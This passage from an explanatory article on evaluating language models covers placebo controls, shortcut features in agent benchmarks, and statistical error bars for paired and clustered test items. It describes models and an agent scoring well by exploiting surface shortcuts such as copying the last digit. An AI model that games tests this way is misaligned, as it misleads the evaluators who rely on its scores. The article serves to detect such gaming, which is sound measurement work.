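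They then created shortcuts by varying five surface features: the file name, the folder depth, the rank in search results, the position of the key records within the document, and the table format. In the version with shortcuts, seven-eighths of the necessary documents had the favourable form of each feature, such as a short file name. In the balanced version, no feature or combination of features helped identify the necessary documents. Both versions had the same questions, records and answers.

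The initial agent scored 81.9% with the shortcuts and 15.2% without them. One automatic method raised the score with shortcuts by 11.7 points, to 93.6%, but raised the score on the balanced version by only 3.0 points, so most of its apparent improvement depended on the shortcuts.

But the agent's 67-point drop probably has more than one cause. The agent could open files only six times per task, and each opening showed three of a document's six records. In the balanced version, one of the two necessary documents always had its key records in the second half, so every task needed at least three openings. In the version with shortcuts, three-quarters of the tasks needed only two. The balanced version would therefore have been harder even for an agent that used no shortcuts.

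The five placebo changes altered line endings, metadata order, trailing spaces, section labels, and the order of low-ranked distractors in the search results. After each change, Zhu and colleagues recomputed every answer from the documents and required it to match the original. This confirmed that the program could change a document's presentation without changing the answer. Zhu and colleagues did not report any model's scores with the placebos, so the placebos do not show how much such changes affect a model.

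### Placebo changes with model scores

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, measured how models react to placebo changes, though in tests for bias rather than shortcuts. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical questions changed DeepSeek-R1's answer to 14.9% of them, while the placebo, rewording a single sentence, changed 14.1%. The two rates were statistically indistinguishable, so the 14.9% alone is not evidence of gender bias.

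The researchers also re-tested an earlier claim that language models are sensitive to a patient's gender and writing style. Of 120 comparisons with reworded text, only five showed a significant effect. The test used just 100 patient descriptions, so it could have missed small effects.

The size of the placebo affects how important the real change looks. On two of the three questions the models answered about each patient, the share of changed answers rose from about 5% when rewording affected 5% of the tokens to about 13% when it affected 60%. A placebo much smaller than the real change will exaggerate the real change's importance, and a much larger one can hide a real effect.

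Yang and colleagues also measured the model's random variation by asking the same question repeatedly. Fourteen of the 24 effects looked real when compared with this variation, but 12 of those disappeared when compared with reworded text. Running the clean version twice is therefore useful but can't replace a placebo.

In the lookup benchmark, a good placebo puts the same added pairs before the answer:

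Placebo: M 8 H 5 K 4 R 7 T 1 B 2
Noisy: K 4 R 7 T 1 B 2 M 8 H 5

Both lists have the same length and the same pairs, but copying the last digit gives the right answer only on the placebo. The answer is also further from the question in the noisy list. To measure the effect of this distance, the tester can put a sentence without digits between the clean list and the question, which adds distance without changing which digit comes last.

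The analysis also needs testing. Yang and colleagues checked that their analysis could detect an obvious effect by swapping the patient's gender and asking whether the patient was male. They also raised the patient's age by one year, which should not affect the answer. For a noise control, the tester can treat the copying program as a model and confirm that the analysis detects the shortcut. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adds a check in which the analysis compares two sets of answers from the same model and should find no difference.

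### How many items

Suppose a model answers 400 lists in each version and scores 66% on the clean lists, 60% on the placebo lists and 50% on the noisy lists. The six-point drop from clean to placebo comes from the mere presence of extra pairs. The further ten-point drop from placebo to noisy may be a sign of copying, but the tester needs to know how much of it could be due to chance.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formulas. For a score of 50% on 400 independent items, the standard error is:

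√(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about ±5 points. Halving its width would take four times as many items. If the tester treated the placebo and noisy scores as coming from unrelated sets of items, the interval around their ten-point difference would be about ±6.9 points.

But both versions use the same 400 lists, so the tester can compare them item by item. Say 56 items (14%) are right with the placebo and wrong with the noise, while 16 (4%) change the other way. The standard error of the difference is then:

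√((0.14 + 0.04 − 0.10²) / 400) ≈ 0.021

This gives an interval of about ±4 points. Items with the same result in both versions no longer add uncertainty from differences in item difficulty. With this many changed answers, 400 items give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 6 points. Detecting a 3-point difference with the same probability would take about 1,560 items.

The difference also gives an estimate of λ, the share of items that the model answers by copying. Copying is always right on the placebo and right 10% of the time on the noisy lists, so λ is the 10-point difference divided by 0.9, or about 11%, with an interval of roughly ±4.5 points. As before, this assumes that the model keeps copying when copying fails. It also assumes that the greater distance from the question does not reduce accuracy.

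### Repeated answers and shared templates

Asking each question several times reduces the uncertainty that comes from the model's own randomness. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, two answers per question reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half. Repeats can't reduce it by more than two-thirds, so after a few repeats, adding questions is better. In a noise control, each repeat can use a new arrangement of the noise, which also averages out lucky and unlucky placements.

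Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows that pairing results by question and averaging repeated answers make smaller differences detectable. On a coding benchmark with 164 problems, two models typically had to differ by 11 points for a significant result when each answered once and the analysis ignored the pairing. Either pairing or averaging alone reduced this to 8 points, and both together reduced it to between 2 and 4. These figures compare different models on the same questions, so the gain may differ when comparing two versions of a test.

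Making the model always choose its most likely answer is not a good substitute. It removes the visible randomness, but it also turns a 60% chance of a correct answer into 100% and a 40% chance into 0%. In another of Miller's examples, the resulting variance is three times the lowest that repeated answers could reach.

The analysis should keep together items that share a template or a text, such as the versions of a GSM-Symbolic problem. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the usual one. The effect was smaller in *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, where keeping items with a shared context together widened intervals by 11% to 27%.

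The solution is again to resample whole templates. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests AI agents on 201 tasks from 47 templates. It draws 47 templates at random, allowing repeats, 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The same method can give an interval for the difference between the placebo and noisy scores, as long as each draw uses the same templates for both versions.

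*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) has 100 templates with 20 versions of each, but the standard error of a model's score in one language is still 2.29 points. That is only slightly lower than 400 independent items would give at 50% accuracy. Halving the error would take about 400 templates. Ten templates are enough to rank the models almost correctly, but a noise control has to measure how much a score drops.

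Resampling also becomes unreliable when there are very few templates. Dahiya and Blondin used only three or four groups of sentence templates in their copying experiments, so they reported intervals based on individual items alongside those based on templates. The lookup benchmark avoids the problem because the program can draw a new list for every item. If the tester instead made 400 items from 40 lists, with ten arrangements of noise per list, they would have to resample the lists.
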